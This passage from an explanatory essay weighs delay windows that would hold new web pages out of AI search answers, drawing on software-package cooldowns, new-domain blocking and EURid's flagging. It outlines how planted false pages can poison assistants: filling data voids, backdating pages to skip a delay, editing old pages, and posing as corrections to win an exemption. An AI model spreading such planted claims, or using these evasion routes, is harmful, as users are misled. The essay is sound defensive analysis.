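Even a fast response can come too late for people who install new releases immediately. *Incident Report* (2026), from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, describes an attack on the popular package LiteLLM. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the malicious upload and blocked the package 72 minutes later. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI now suggests waiting three days before installing a new release, except for security fixes.

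PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. It can act this quickly because it controls the whole package collection. Nobody has comparable control over the web. A search company can remove a page from its own index, but it can't take the page offline or remove it from another company's index.

Package managers also show how a small exception can undo a rule. By default, pnpm now waits one day before installing a new version of a package. Santos-Grueiro notes that this default is "loose", meaning that pnpm will install one released more recently if no older version fits the request. An AI search system with the same exception would use a new page whenever it had no older page on the subject. It would use the Ulvexa post immediately, because a data void has no older pages.

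### When the clock starts and stops

A package registry records when someone uploaded each version. A web page usually shows only the date its author chose, so an attacker could skip the delay window by putting last month's date on a new page. An assistant would have to count from the day a crawler first fetched the page. This is safer but penalises honest sites that crawlers seldom visit. Under a seven-day rule, a page first fetched on day 10 would wait until day 17.

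Age rules can also miss edits to existing content. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes an attack in June 2026 that redirected 23 existing version labels to malicious code. The attackers published no new version, so a rule based on a version's age would have missed the attack. Similarly, a ten-year-old web page would pass any age test minutes after someone added a false claim to it.

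When a page is edited, an assistant could keep using the old text until the new text has waited long enough. Schneider recommends the equivalent for software, which is to fix each program to an exact copy of the code it depends on. Restarting the delay for the whole page after every edit would work less well, because pages that change daily, such as a hospital's home page, would never become available.

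The assistant also has to check the page again when the window ends. Otherwise, if a crawler stores a false page on day 1 and the site removes it on day 3, the assistant could still start using the stored copy on day 7, and the wait would have achieved nothing. This is a realistic risk, since several assistants kept citing the Fudan team's posts after the team had deleted them.

### Blocking new domains

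Some companies block their employees from visiting recently registered domains. *Newly Registered Domains*, a 2019 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that more than 70% of new domains were "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Should Companies Block Newly Registered Domains?*, Palo Alto Networks advised blocking new domains for 32 days.

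The study found that only 1.27% of new domains were malicious. The 70% figure greatly overstates the danger because it also includes "suspicious" domains, some of which are merely parked, meaning their owners have registered them but not yet used them for a proper website. The malicious share is still about 18 times the rate for the 10,000 most popular domains, but blocking every new domain would block about 78 others for each malicious one.

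Thirty-two days may also be too short. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long phishing domains took to appear on blocklists. For domains that criminals had registered themselves, the median was 16.3 days but the average was 206.4, because some went undetected for years. If these domains were active throughout and demand was steady, a seven-day window would remove at most six days of exposure per domain, or about 3%, and a 32-day window at most 15%.

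Those assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Criminals may leave a domain unused for months before an attack, and a blocklist can miss a site that has already shut down. Unit 42 says that most malicious new domains are active for only a few hours or days. A short window would stop many of these, because the sites would be gone before the assistant could use them.

In AI search, an age rule for domains wouldn't affect posts on Sohu, Reddit or YouTube, because those domains are old. A delay window would have to apply to the individual page.

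### What a week's wait costs

The LiteLLM attack also shows how quickly a warning can lose its value. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, so an assistant that ignored every page less than a day old couldn't have warned a programmer in time to prevent a download. An evacuation order or a change to a polling station can become useless just as fast. A food recall may stay relevant for longer, but it helps most if it reaches people before they eat the food.

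The model's assumption of steady demand fits such events poorly. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites earlier research in which public attention to a subject rose shortly before new Wikipedia articles about it appeared. People may therefore ask about an event most often when pages about it are new.

Suppose interest in a subject halves every day, and the assistant would normally use a new page after one day. A seven-day window then prevents 98.4% of the answers that would have used a true page and, if λ is 0.01, 98.5% of those that would have used a false one. Because the window blocks true and false pages almost equally, the result is much the same as if the assistant refused to discuss the event.

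Honest pages also greatly outnumber false ones in most settings. If 1 new page in 100 is false and each page would contribute to 100 answers a day, delaying them all by an extra six days prevents at most 600 false answers for every 100 new pages. It also keeps true pages out of 59,400 answers. The delay is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 99 times as much harm as leaving a true page out of an answer. A fake bank phone number could be that harmful, but the wrong opening hours for a restaurant probably aren't. Delaying a true page also does less harm when older pages can answer the question just as well.

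Evidence on how much fresh pages improve AI answers is limited. The answers to Full Fact's questions before and after its fact-checks are fairly direct evidence that a new page can help, but the Stanford test on PolitiFact claims suggests that assistants with web search don't always find the right page.

A more useful experiment would ask the same assistant the same questions several times, letting it use pages published up to the present, then only up to yesterday, then only up to last week. Testing questions about news, health, shopping and software separately would show where a delay reduces accuracy the most.

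### Corrections have to wait too

A uniform window delays corrections along with false claims. Suppose a false page appears on Monday and a fact-check on Wednesday. If both normally reach AI answers after one day, the false claim appears there two days before the fact-check does. If both have to wait seven days, the gap is still two days but starts six days later.

The outcome is worse when the false page is already old. If an airline posts a warning today about a scam number that has been online for a month, a seven-day window leaves the scammer unchallenged for an extra six days.

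Software tools avoid this by exempting fixes from the delay. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a program's packages. The wait doesn't apply to security updates. An assistant could likewise skip the wait for fact-checks, official warnings and deletions.

If corrections are exempt from the delay, an attacker may label a false page a correction. Readers commenting on Brockmeier's article raised the same worry about software. One suggested letting an upload skip the queue if it came with an official vulnerability report, and another replied that anyone can issue one. An exemption for AI search would therefore have to depend on who published the correction, such as a regulator or an established fact-checker, rather than on how the page is labeled.

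### One delay or several

Existing systems differ in what they delay and what they exempt:

| Rule | Wait | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm default | 1 day | Newer versions when no older one fits |
| Dependabot default | 3 days | Security updates |
| English Wikipedia's "noindex" tag | Until review, or 90 days | Articles by trusted editors |
| Palo Alto Networks' advice on new domains | 32 days | None specified |
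| .eu domain registry | Until the registry has checked the domain | Domains that its software doesn't flag |

The .eu registry, EURid, has the most selective approach. Janssen (2023), in *eu, .ευ & .ею and DNS Abuse*, explains that software assesses each new domain at registration. The registry delays activation only for domains the software flags as potentially malicious, and starts a validation process for them.

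EURid says that outside evidence of abuse confirmed 75% of the flags. That is a far higher share than blocking every new domain would achieve, although it doesn't show how many malicious domains the software missed. A search company could similarly hold back only certain new pages, such as those that give a phone number for a well-known brand or make medical claims about an otherwise unknown product.

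Users who have to choose the delay themselves more often choose simple rules. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 135 popular projects that had adopted a delay before it became the default. Counting each kind of software package within a project separately, they found that 64.3% of those with a general delay used seven days. Dependabot also has separate settings for major, minor and patch updates, but each was used in less than 10% of cases.

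This suggests that most people wouldn't adjust a detailed set of delays in an AI assistant either. But an AI company could set them for everyone, as it already does with its search rankings.

Setting delays by topic works best where false claims are harmful and new information is rarely urgent. A long delay for pages about supplements would do little harm if recalls from regulators were exempt. Delays work worst for breaking news, where users need new pages most and where planted pages did best in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. Exempting established news organizations would let the assistant use some coverage during a short delay, but it would still miss an accurate first report from an unknown local website.

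The delay also shouldn't apply when a user pastes a page's address and asks for a summary. The user has already found the page, so refusing to read it offers little protection. The assistant could mention that the page is new.

### Warnings, refusals and Google's policy on news

An assistant could also use a new page at once but attach a warning. For the Ulvexa post, it could say that the safety claim comes from a single page that appeared yesterday and that it found no independent support. In a real emergency, the same warning would take only a moment to read.

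The warning has to come before the claim and identify it as doubtful, which a general reminder that AI can make mistakes doesn't do. In NPR's test, Meta AI's warning didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. None of the field experiments tested whether people who saw a warning were less likely to believe the claim, so its effect is unknown.

An assistant can also decline to answer. Google (2024) said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news topics, "where freshness and factuality are important". This amounts to a delay window for a whole category of questions, and people still get ordinary search results while the news develops.

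Google doesn't appear to have been applying this policy broadly by July 2026. AI Overviews appeared for nearly all of NPR's questions, including some about an attack the month before. Some of the stories were months old, so Google may not have counted them as hard news. But the policy was either much narrower than the 2024 statement suggests or no longer in force.

Google has also said that it limits AI Overviews for searches with little high-quality information, which it calls "data voids". These limits evidently miss some cases, including both of Germain's invented pages.

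Other companies have been moving away from refusals, judging by NewsGuard's audits. Users presumably prefer an answer, and refusing to answer a question about a real emergency could do harm.

An assistant can still answer the parts of a question that have been verified. On the night of the Bondi attack, it could have reported what established news organizations had confirmed and said that the name of the man who disarmed the gunman was still unverified. That would have withheld only his name, for a few hours.
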